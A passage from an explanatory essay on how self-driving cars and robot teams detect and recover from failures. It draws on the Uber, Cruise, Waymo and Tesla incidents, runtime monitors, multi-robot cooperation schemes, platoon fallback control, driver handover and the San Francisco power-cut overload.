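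The software finally calculated that a collision was imminent about 1.2 seconds before it happened. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the software then suppressed any extreme braking or steering, which Uber intended to reduce erratic behaviour. The suppression lasted one second. Uber relied on the human operator to handle emergencies during that second, but she was not watching the road. The technical account is in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

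Uber's reason for the delay was that a car that brakes hard for every false alarm may be hit by the car behind. But when the software recognised the danger, the car was roughly 23 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 19 metres a second. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut its speed at impact to about 7 metres a second, compared with the actual speed of about 17.

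Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through newer software. In the replay, the car identified the pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Because both versions had the same sensor data, this is close to the comparison needed to test the claim about world models. But Uber had also changed many other parts of the software, so the replay can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the movement history.

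A runtime monitor might also have helped. If the software changes an object's label several times in five seconds, it isn't classifying the object reliably, and a simple rule could slow the car whenever such an object is near its path. Engineers would first need to know how often labels change this quickly on ordinary trips. If it happens once a minute in city traffic, a car with this rule would keep slowing down.

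### The safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

The software in Tempe took too long to respond. In San Francisco, on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi stopped after a collision, then caused further harm with a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer.

A human-driven Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent concluded that, in the first impact, the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site, reports the further conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident.

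The world model failed after that. The woman fell, and most of her body was outside the lidar's view. The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, for which the planned response was to pull over. Instead of staying stopped, the car moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The software had enough information to avoid dragging the pedestrian. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that her feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera from the impact until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. It also misjudged the car's position, so it did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found no problem with the sensors or the vehicle's maintenance,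 so a monitor that checked only the hardware would have found no fault.

A much cruder check seems to have ended the manoeuvre. According to the commissioned reports, the car stopped when its software detected that the wheels were turning unevenly and attributed this to a mechanical problem, not to somebody being underneath. Like the aircraft in Colorado that landed itself because of a wrong conclusion about its pilots, the car took the right action because of a mistaken diagnosis, but it stopped far too late.

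Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. It was dangerous here only because the model had lost track of the pedestrian. If stopping in the lane does 1 unit of harm on average, and pulling over does 200 units when somebody is under the car and none otherwise, then stopping in the lane is better whenever the chance that somebody is there exceeds 1 in 200. The software had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of the car, had detected an impact, and could no longer find her. Even without knowing her location, it had enough information to put the chance far above 1 in 200.

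A person would probably have reasoned this way. The report, quoted by IoT World Today, concluded that an "alert and attentive human driver" would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. A machine can follow the same rule without understanding it. If a person it is tracking disappears close to the car, it stays still until someone has checked. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its 950 cars to make them stay put after more kinds of collision. The outcome then depends less on the car diagnosing the collision correctly, but more cars stand in traffic after minor bumps.

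The accident became a scandal partly because of what Cruise told regulators. The company acknowledged that California had suspended its driverless permits, and that one reason the state gave was Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Koopman (2024), a Carnegie Mellon safety engineer who reconstructed the events from the two commissioned reports, writes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%. Outsiders can study the technical causes in detail only because Cruise published a report under pressure, whereas aviation investigators don't depend on a manufacturer's willingness to publish one.

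### Floodwater and closed freeways

Waymo, the largest operator of robotaxis in the United States, filed two recalls in 2026 over road conditions. Because Waymo owns the vehicles, it could change their software or restrict where they drive without taking any of them to a garage.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep and drove on at a reduced speed, according to the company's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered 3,791 driving systems that might "slow but not stop" in such conditions on faster roads.

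Here the world model was right about the water, but the car responded wrongly. Slowing down is reasonable for a shallow puddle, but in deep water the car can lose control at any speed. The car's sensors detect the surface but may not be able to measure the depth. If one in 50 such stretches is too deep, stopping at all of them is better as long as driving into deep water is more than 49 times as bad as a needless stop.

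On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and map changes. This interim remedy didn't change how the cars respond to floodwater. It is a sensible precaution, because cars that avoid floodwater don't have to judge its depth, but it won't help if a water main bursts on a dry day. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

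The other recall concerned freeway construction zones, which the cars sometimes failed to recognise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

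On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second possibility resembles the flood, because the model may have been correct but the decision was wrong.

Seven failures in one day also show that robotaxis aren't independent of one another. Seven human drivers might all miss the same badly placed cones, but they differ in experience and attention, whereas Waymo's cars run the same software. A single weakness can therefore affect every car that meets the same layout, much as one error shut down both guidance units on Ariane 5. Shared software also lets Waymo fix every car with one correction. The company began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway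 driving on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when the car may be in one. This last change is the most useful for safety, because a car that slows only after identifying the cones with high confidence may enter the zone at full speed. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had shown that many cars may need help at once.

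Neither filing mentions an injury. They also don't state how many flooded roads and construction zones the cars had handled correctly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

### Detecting a blinded camera

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. That person may need a warning when the cameras don't have a clear view.

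In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", which monitors for glare, fog, dust and similar conditions as the car drives. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed that stage of the investigation.

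In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

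A late warning can be nearly useless. A car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who takes two seconds to respond adds another 60, for a total of 124 metres. If fog limits the camera's view to 60 metres, a warning triggered by the sight of a stationary car comes too late, so the monitor has to react to the fog itself. At that visibility, the car would have to slow to about 65 km/h for the driver to stop in time.

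A camera system cannot easily make this judgement from its own images. An empty road can look similar to one whose traffic has vanished into the glare, so a common-cause failure may mislead both the monitor and the driving software. A radar would provide a partly independent check, because fog and glare affect it much less. If the radar detected a vehicle 100 metres ahead and the cameras did not, the disagreement would serve as a warning.

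NHTSA appears interested in this question. In its letter to Tesla of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us". It also asks how many correct warnings, false alarms and missed detections the monitor produced in tests, and how long the monitor took to warn the driver after an obstruction came into view. Finally, it asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether these caused the monitor to miss more real problems.

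Another question in the letter is about a change in 2024, when Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If the driver doesn't notice the alert, the monitor is of little use, however well it detects fog.

The investigation has reached no conclusion. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions. The investigation was apparently still open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) discussed it alongside a new crash, in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had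 been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor works, because a warning that prevents a crash leaves no crash to report, and investigators see mainly the failures. NHTSA also believes that gaps Tesla described in its data could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The agency has requested figures that would let it calculate both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Until somebody publishes them, the crashes show only that the monitor has missed conditions it was built to detect.

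### World models used only for testing

The world models discussed so far run inside the car while it drives. Companies also use the term for software that generates artificial streets for testing the car's driving software. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model, based on a video-generating model from Google DeepMind. It produces artificial camera and lidar data, including data for scenes that the company's cars have rarely or never encountered.

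A better simulator can improve a driverless car's safety only indirectly, if engineers use it to find a weakness and then correct the driving software. The simulator doesn't run in the car, so it can't help the car detect a flood on the road. People can easily mistake an announcement of a better simulator for evidence that the car itself interprets its surroundings better.

Simulation could be very useful for rare events. If a car meets a dangerously flooded road once in two million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet about 50 a year, all of them risky. Engineers with a simulator could generate thousands in an afternoon. They could vary the depth of the water, the light and the traffic behind the car, then compare versions of the software that stop, slow down or turn around.

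If a car's own model misplaces a cyclist, the next sensor reading may correct it. A mistake in a simulator can leave every car in the fleet with the same weakness. For example, if simulated floodwater always reflects the sky, engineers may approve software that recognises only reflective water. They therefore need to check some simulated results against real recordings or track tests.

A simulator also can't determine how common an event is, which can only be learned from experience on real roads. Suppose the software fails in 2% of simulated floods. If cars encounter such floods once every two million miles, that is one failure every 100 million miles. If they encounter them once every 20,000 miles, it is one failure every million miles.

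### What the fleet's crash record shows

In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's own researchers examined 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a person at the wheel. They estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, adjusting for street type and unreported crashes. Compared with that estimate, Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and about 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

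These large differences are strong evidence that driverless cars are not more dangerous than human drivers, despite the failures described above. The estimate for serious injuries is imprecise because such crashes are rare. The comparison also covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where the cars later drove into construction zones, so it doesn't measure how they perform there.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also can't show what self-monitoring or world models contribute, because the two differ in dozens of ways. The cars don't drink, text or fall asleep, they are programmed to respect speed limits, and their sensors cover all directions at once. Waymo also chooses where and when they drive, and remote staff can help in confusing situations.

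Suppose that over the same distance, people cause 100 injury crashes and the robotaxis cause 20. Sobriety, attention and lower speeds might account for 75 of the 80 prevented crashes and the self-checks for five, or the self-checks might account for 40. The comparison would show the same 80% reduction either way.

Testing a new monitor by giving it to a random half of the fleet and comparing the two halves would take a great deal of driving, because robotaxis crash so rarely. If there were one injury crash per million miles and each half drove 50 million miles, each would have about 50 crashes, and the difference between them would typically vary by about 10 through chance alone. A monitor that prevented 10% of crashes would change the count by only five. To detect an effect of this size with reasonable confidence, each half would need to drive about 800 million miles.

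Near misses are more common than crashes, so studying them gives an answer sooner. Engineers can also install a monitor that records when it would have intervened but can't control the car. They can use the recordings to measure its false alarm rate without risk to anyone, and to check whether it would have raised an alarm before the crashes and near misses that occurred. The recordings can't show what would have happened after an intervention, as the Cruise accident illustrates, so engineers have to test that on a track or in a simulation.

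### Comparisons in simulation

Many researchers who run such simulations study end-to-end driving systems, in which one large neural network turns camera images into a planned path. These systems are hard to inspect, so an external check is appealing.

*Argus* (2025) adds a runtime monitor to end-to-end driving systems. The monitor looks for hazards and takes over when the planned path appears unsafe, much like the Simplex arrangement in aircraft. The paper concludes from large-scale experiments that the framework is efficient, improves driving performance and prevents safety violations.

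This supports the claim that monitoring can help, but mainly for systems that crash often. A commercial robotaxi makes few of the obvious mistakes that a monitor catches most easily, so monitoring may help it as little as the safety filter helped the well-trained robot arm.

A useful control would be a plain emergency brake that stops the car whenever anything is too close to its path. A sophisticated monitor is worth its extra complexity only if it prevents more crashes than the brake does, or the same number with far fewer needless stops.

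*Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (2026) tests the contribution of a world model more directly. It gives a driving network called RRDrive a map of risk around the car, which combines fixed obstacles, lanes and moving road users and covers the next few moments as well as the present. RRDrive uses the map to generate possible paths and again to score each one. The researchers compared three versions:

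| Risk information | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9367 |
| Predicted from the car's sensors | 0.9400 |
| Perfect | 0.9506 |

Perfect information raised the score by 0.0139, while the predicted map raised it by only 0.0033, so about three quarters of the possible benefit was lost when the system had to work out the risks for itself. The paper reasonably treats the remaining gain as evidence that the approach works without perfect information. The paper names forecasting moving objects over several steps as the main remaining limitation, which Uber's software also failed to do in Tempe.

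The benchmark's score makes a small gain hard to interpret. In its usual form, it is

score = C × R × (5P + 5T + 2F) / 12

- C is 1 if the car causes no collision and falls to 0 for a serious one.
- R is 1 if the car stays on the drivable road and 0 otherwise.
- P measures progress along the route.
- T measures whether the car keeps a safe time margin from others.
- F measures comfort.

A gain of 0.0033 could mean that the risk map turned a complete failure into a typical success in about one scene out of 285, or that the cars made less than one percentage point more progress and collided just as often. The separate collision figures are much more important than the total for judging safety.

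The benchmark is also an easier test than a real drive. It carries out each plan for only a few seconds, so an early mistake can't lead to a worse one a minute later. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a pedestrian won't step back when the car fails to brake.

*Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Its method, DRiF, also trains a driving network to predict risk. It uses engineers' safety rules only to decide which of two situations is riskier, so the engineers don't have to put an exact number on every danger. For example, a rule might rank a cyclist three metres ahead as riskier than one 20 metres ahead, without specifying how much riskier. The paper reports consistent improvements in the driving score, the share of successful drives and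 the collision measures.

DRiF learns to predict risk and to plan at the same time, using the same internal representation of the street. Learning to predict risk may therefore have improved the network's driving in general, and an engineer can't assume that the predictions would also work as an independent check on the plan.

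## Does sharing state and intentions help when cooperation breaks down?

A group of machines can fail even when most of its members work properly. Suppose two delivery robots are carrying a wardrobe together. One robot's motor might burn out while the other keeps pushing. Both robots might work, but the radio message "stop, there's a step" never arrives. Or every message might arrive, but one robot's software lists the customer's address as number 12 and the other's lists it as number 21. All three are cooperation failures, because the robots depend on each other and their actions no longer fit together.

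A robot that monitors only itself can detect its own burnt-out motor, but it needs some information about its partner to detect a lost message or a disagreement about the address. How much information to share is a practical question, since messages take time and bandwidth, and a wrong message can mislead a partner that was working correctly.

### A duty to tell the others

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed an influential theory of joint intention in "Teamwork" (1991). On their account, a team is committed to a shared goal under these conditions:

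- The members mutually believe that they haven't yet achieved the goal.
- They mutually believe that they all want to achieve it.
- Each stays committed until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

Mutual belief is demanding because each member must believe the fact, believe that the others believe it, believe that the others believe everyone else believes it, and so on.

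The theory explains why a team member can't just leave. Suppose one of the wardrobe robots learns that the customer has moved abroad, which makes the delivery impossible. A robot working alone could drop the goal, but a robot in a team must adopt a new goal of making it mutually believed that the delivery is impossible, after which its partner stops pushing too.

Milind Tambe implemented the theory in software called STEAM in 1997 and tested it on simulated helicopters and football players. His earlier simulated helicopters had followed plans written for each situation, and they failed in ways nobody had anticipated. In one run, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander finished the mission and flew home without telling the others.

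STEAM applies the duty to communicate to every shared task, so engineers don't have to write a separate rule for each. It also stores which roles a task depends on. If the only scout helicopter is lost, the software can infer that the scouting has failed and give the role to another helicopter.

Announcing everything would be wasteful, and a military radio message can reveal a helicopter's position. In simplified form, STEAM sends a message when

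chance that the partner doesn't already know × cost of the resulting breakdown > cost of the message

If carrying on after a cancelled delivery would waste 600 seconds, and there is a 30% chance that the partner hasn't noticed the cancellation, staying silent wastes 180 seconds on average. A message that takes one second is therefore well worth sending. If the partner is looking straight at a "road closed" sign, the chance of missing the closure might be only 0.1%. Silence would then waste 0.6 seconds on average, which is less time than the message takes.

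Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that no finite exchange of messages can produce full mutual belief if messages can get lost, so robots using an unreliable radio can't fully satisfy the theory. If robot A reports that the delivery is off, it can't be sure that the report arrived. Robot B can acknowledge the report, but can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, so A would have to acknowledge that too. Engineers settle for a high probability that a message gets through. If each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is one in 1,000. In a tunnel, though, all three will probably be lost.

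The duty to communicate is also useless for a robot that has lost power. Its partners have to notice the failure without being told.

### Recovering with very little information

Lynne Parker's ALLIANCE architecture (1998) handles partners that stop communicating by using two numbers that work like impatience and resignation. Each robot regularly broadcasts which task it is doing. It also keeps a motivation score for every task it could do, and starts a task when the score passes a threshold. The score rises over time, but more slowly while another robot reports doing the task. This slowdown ends when the reports stop or after a limited period, so another robot can take over. A robot that has made no progress for too long gives up its task.

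Suppose the threshold is 100 and the score rises by 10 points a second for a task nobody is doing. While another robot reports doing it, the score rises by only one point a second, but this slower rate lasts at most 30 seconds. If that robot breaks down and stops broadcasting, its partner takes over within ten seconds. If it gets stuck against a wall but keeps broadcasting "moving the barrel", the partner's score reaches 30 after 30 seconds and then climbs at the faster rate, so the partner takes over after 37 seconds without diagnosing what went wrong.

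Parker demonstrated the architecture on a small team of real robots that cleaned up a mock toxic spill in a laboratory. The architecture still works when messages are lost, although two robots may then do the same job.

The time limit matters as much here as the threshold does in a runtime monitor. If the limit is short, a partner may take over from a robot that is making slow progress on a difficult job. A longer limit prevents this, but it leaves jobs undone for longer after a true breakdown.

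Anders Christensen, Rehan O'Grady and Marco Dorigo needed even less information in "From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots" (2009). Each robot in their swarm flashes its lights at regular intervals. When it detects a neighbour's flash, it makes its own next flash slightly earlier, and eventually the whole swarm flashes together, as some fireflies do. A robot that has completely broken down stays dark when its neighbours flash, so they can identify it without radio, names or a central computer. They tested this on real robots and in simulation. In their tests of self-repair, where the repairs were simulated, the swarm survived fairly high failure rates.

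A flash shows only that the part of the robot that controls the lights still works. Winfield and Julien Nembrini pointed out in 2006 that a partly failed robot can do more harm to a swarm than one that has failed completely. If its motors fail but its signals continue, the others may keep treating it as a member and stay near it, which holds the swarm back. ALLIANCE handles this kind of fault better because it limits how long a robot can keep claiming a task.

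Both systems show that a group can recover from many breakdowns without sharing plans, beliefs or diagnoses. Knowing that a partner is still running and that the job is getting done may be enough. The warehouse experiment cited by Meertens and colleagues also showed that more information doesn't always help.

But failures in these tasks were easy to recover from, because any robot could take over any job and a delay of half a minute did no damage. Two robots carrying a wardrobe down a flight of stairs would have less than half a minute to recover.

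### A platoon that loses its radio link

Vehicles that drive close together in a platoon have even less time to react. Each one measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead with radar. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, it also receives the acceleration that the vehicle ahead is about to apply. This shared intention arrives before the vehicle ahead has slowed enough for radar to detect the change.

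Without the message, each driver or controller reacts a little late and brakes a little harder to compensate. Suppose the leader slows by 2 km/h and each follower slows by 20% more than the vehicle in front. The tenth follower then slows by more than 12 km/h (2 × 1.2¹⁰). Engineers call a platoon string stable if such disturbances shrink as they pass backwards. A longer gap gives each vehicle more time to react smoothly, so any controller has a minimum gap at which the platoon stays string stable.

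When the radio link fails, a car can fall back on ordinary adaptive cruise control, which uses radar alone and needs a much wider gap. In "Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control" (2015), Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues proposed an intermediate option, in which the car estimates the acceleration of the vehicle ahead and uses that estimate in place of the missing message. The car adds the relative speed from its radar to its own speed to get the speed of the vehicle ahead, then estimates acceleration from how that speed changes. Because radar readings are noisy, the software combines them with a simple model of how vehicles usually accelerate.

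The table gives the shortest string-stable gaps for their controller and vehicle model. I added the distances at 90 km/h, which exclude a few metres of fixed spacing.

| What the following car has | Shortest gap | Distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Intended acceleration, by radio | 0.25 s | 6 m |
| Estimated acceleration, from radar | 1.23 s | 31 m |
| No acceleration data | 3.16 s | 79 m |

Sharing an intention lets the cars drive 73 metres closer together than they could without any information about acceleration. A model of the other vehicle's motion achieves 48 metres of that reduction without communication, which is a good result for world-modelling. The remaining 25 metres are needed because the following car has to detect what the vehicle ahead is doing instead of being told what it is about to do.

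A car that drops back at 2 metres a second relative to the car ahead needs about 12 seconds to widen its gap from 6 metres to 31, and about 36 seconds to reach 79. Until then, it is closer to the car ahead than its fallback was designed for. Ploeg and colleagues therefore also proposed a criterion for switching to the fallback when messages are late, before the link fails completely. In simulations and in experiments with real cars, the estimate damped disturbances noticeably better than ordinary adaptive cruise control.

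String stability doesn't guarantee that cars will avoid a collision. If a car following at 6 metres lost the radio link just as the leader made an emergency stop, it would depend heavily on its radar and brakes. The estimate reduces the danger, but only a wider gap would give a comfortable safety margin.

### Sharing only what the others need

Cars in a platoon use a standard set in advance for what to send and what it means, but machines from different makers often have no such standard. Deroy, Bacciu and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Awareness Across Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this problem deserves more attention than the pursuit of general intelligence. They prefer specialised systems because these use less energy and are easier to explain and regulate, but they accept that such systems then have to work together. Their examples include delivery robots with different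 maps of the same streets, and medical software that has to pass a diagnosis to a separate program that recommends treatment.

Deroy and colleagues argue that machines need not become conscious to cooperate flexibly, as some people expect. They say most theories treat consciousness as a way to integrate information within one organism, so that it can settle on one course of action. Coordinating several machines instead requires what they call collaborative awareness, in which each machine shares selected states with the others.

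They distinguish shared awareness from consciousness in three ways. It isn't private, since every participant has the same access to it. It can be brief, for instance lasting only while two machines are close to each other. It can also be partial. A robot might send its position to nearby robots, its battery level to its operator and its confidence to a user. They call this "selective telepathy".

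Two delivery robots from rival companies might meet on a pavement too narrow for both. Each needs to know the other's position, its planned path for the next few seconds and whether it can reverse. They can then use a simple rule to decide which one backs up, without sharing their camera images or what is in their parcels.

The proposal comes from a perspective paper with no experiments, and its argument for sharing does not depend on its argument for specialised machines. Two general-purpose robots would also block the pavement if neither had the other's plan. Selective sharing is therefore worth having whether specialised or general-purpose AI turns out better.

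The main difficulty is deciding in advance what the other machines will need to know. If an engineer leaves out "can't reverse" because every robot in the company's own fleet can reverse, other machines won't be told when a robot can't. Messages must also have the same meaning for every machine. If one robot reports the position of its centre and another reports the position of its front bumper, they may be half a metre closer than their software calculates.

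Sharing can spread mistakes as well. Suppose each robot wrongly reports an open street as blocked 5% of the time. Two robots that check independently will both make this error only 0.25% of the time, so agreement between them is good evidence. But if the second robot is passing on the first one's report, it adds no evidence, and software that counts it as a second observation will greatly overestimate the chance that the street is blocked. Robots therefore need to mark which reports come from their own sensors.

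#### What EMERGE has demonstrated

Several of the same researchers work on EMERGE, a project funded under the European "Awareness inside" call. Bacciu, Ambriola and colleagues (2024), in *EMERGE*, describe the project's aim as awareness that emerges in a group of simple machines with no common language. They propose to measure this awareness by comparing how well systems perform a task with and without a given awareness ability.

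The three test cases are a squid-like soft robot that learns to swim with whatever tentacles people attach to it, a warehouse swarm that users can take out of the box and start, and robot arms from different companies that stock shop shelves together without exchanging data directly. In the shelf-stocking test, each arm would have to infer the others' plans from their movements, much as Ploeg's car infers acceleration.

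CORDIS's *Emergent awareness from minimal collectives*, which covers the project's results up to March 2025, lists practical demonstrations of robot-arm manipulation, swarm logistics and soft-robot control. It also reports more than 30 building blocks for the project's computing system, with "physical and computational demonstrations", and experiments on ethical risks with over 3,000 human participants. The summary doesn't separate hardware results from simulated ones, and it gives no success rates or comparisons with groups that lack shared awareness. The demonstrations show that the project has built working tools, but they are not yet evidence that shared awareness helps a group recover from a failure.

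The same test applies to SymAware, whose drones and driverless vehicles are meant to take account of other agents' intentions. A good experiment would run the same group with four levels of sharing: nothing, a regular "still working" signal, current task and progress, and full intentions. Researchers would stop one robot, block some of the messages and give one robot a wrong map, each in separate runs. I expect the simple signal to provide most of the benefit when a robot stops. Shared intentions should matter more when a robot has the wrong map, because it will keep signalling that it is working.

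### When should a driver take over?

Machines also have to cooperate with people, who can't exchange data with them many times a second. When a car can drive itself only on some roads, the driver must take over before the car reaches a road it can't handle. A sudden alarm leaves the driver little time (UN Regulation No. 157 allows ten seconds), so it would help if the car could announce the handover well in advance.

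De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024) built a system, described in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, that estimates how long the automation will remain fit to drive and, when the driver is in control, how long until the automation could take over. The car displays these times on a screen, and lights on the dashboard and steering wheel signal an upcoming change of control. The system was part of a European project called Mediator, in which a central program also monitored the driver and recommended whichever was fitter to drive, the driver or the automation.

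The researchers used a modified Volvo XC90 with an existing driver-assistance system that steered and controlled speed under supervision. Treating the system as a black box, they recorded its availability and the road conditions over 20 hours on a 60-kilometre route, then looked for conditions that coincided with its being available. The conditions they chose were a main or rural road, a visible centre line, and no sharp bends, turnings or roundabouts. A map of the route ahead can then be used to forecast how long the system will stay available. For example, if the next roundabout is 1,500 metres away and the car is travelling at 25 metres a second, the automation has 60 seconds left.

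The car should time its warning according to what the driver is doing. Someone watching the road might need 10 seconds to take over properly, and someone reading a message might need 30. With a margin of 10 seconds, the car should alert the first driver 20 seconds before the roundabout and the second 40 seconds before. At this speed, those times correspond to 500 and 1,000 metres.

De Campos and colleagues checked the forecasts on another route, then collected 70 hours of driving on public roads with seven test drivers. All seven worked for the companies involved and were familiar with prototype cars, so ordinary drivers may respond differently. The system could anticipate a roundabout but not low sun that hides the lane markings. It had no live weather or traffic information during these drives, although the team studied the value of such information in simulation.

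Its forecasts also predicted whether the assistance system would be available, not whether it would drive safely. A system may report that it is available and then steer badly, as Tesla's cars did in poor visibility, and a forecast trained on such reports would repeat their mistakes. The researchers partly guarded against this by ruling out city streets, even where the system would switch on. To test whether earlier notice makes handovers safer, they would need to compare it with an ordinary last-minute alarm and measure how well people drive in the seconds after they take over.

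### Noticing a mistake from a person's reaction

A machine can also get information from a person's nonverbal reactions. If a robot puts a plate on the edge of a table and a person nearby gasps, the gasp is evidence of an error that the robot's sensors may have missed.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, describe researchers using people's gaze and facial expressions to infer that a robot has failed. They also cite Stiber and colleagues, who found that people react faster and more expressively to severe failures, with exclamations, smiles or exaggerated faces. The worst errors should therefore be the easiest to detect.

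A reaction usually shows that something is wrong, but not what. Tabatabaei and colleagues' own experiment shows how much this matters for recovery. A robot arm and a person assembled puzzles of seven flat pieces, four for the robot and three for the person. The researchers made the robot fail in one of three ways: it froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the space for a parallelogram, or left its gripper open and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

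They also scripted the robot's responses. In one version, it continued as if nothing had happened. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. In the third, it named the error, apologised, and corrected a misplaced or dropped piece itself. A robot that had only detected a frown could truthfully say that something might have gone wrong, but it would need its own sensors to detect that the gripper had stayed open.

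The 54 participants rated the robots that acknowledged their failures higher than the one that didn't. Whether the robots deserved those ratings is a question about trust. The experiment doesn't test whether a robot can detect its own failures, because the researchers told the robot in advance when it would fail. A robot that relied on people's facial expressions to detect failures would sometimes miss one, and would sometimes apologise for a good move because the person's expression had changed for an unrelated reason.

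The method has two further limits. People react to an error after it happens, when the robot may already have dropped the plate. Somebody also has to be watching, and the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was not. Reactions are a useful addition to the failure detectors described earlier, because a person's judgement is fairly independent of the robot's neural network, but these limits make them a poor replacement.

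### The San Francisco power cut

The simplest way for a machine to cooperate when it is uncertain is to request help from a person. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left hundreds of machines uncertain at the same time.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

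The cars had few problems for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in a filing to the state regulator. Its software detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited for a reply. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back.

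Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, and some stopped more than once, a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco. The county transport authority, SFCTA, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both incorrectly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Of the 1,593 stops, some were caused by ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

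The remaining stops had serious consequences. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

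#### Why the requests piled up

KQED reports that Waymo had about 70 remote workers for some 3,000 cars across the country. A calculation with invented rates shows how quickly the blackout could overwhelm them. If all 70 are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute. When each car asks once an hour, only 50 requests arrive per minute, and nobody waits. But if 800 cars enter the blackout and each asks every three minutes, those cars alone send about 267 requests a minute, nearly twice what the staff can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are stopped in the road waiting for answers that few are left to send new requests.

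Each car's caution was reasonable by itself, since waiting a few seconds at one junction does little harm and driving into cross traffic could kill someone. But a designer who weighs those two risks for a single car will probably assume that help is available. This was another common-cause failure, because the power cut made all the cars uncertain and overloaded the people who served as their fallback.

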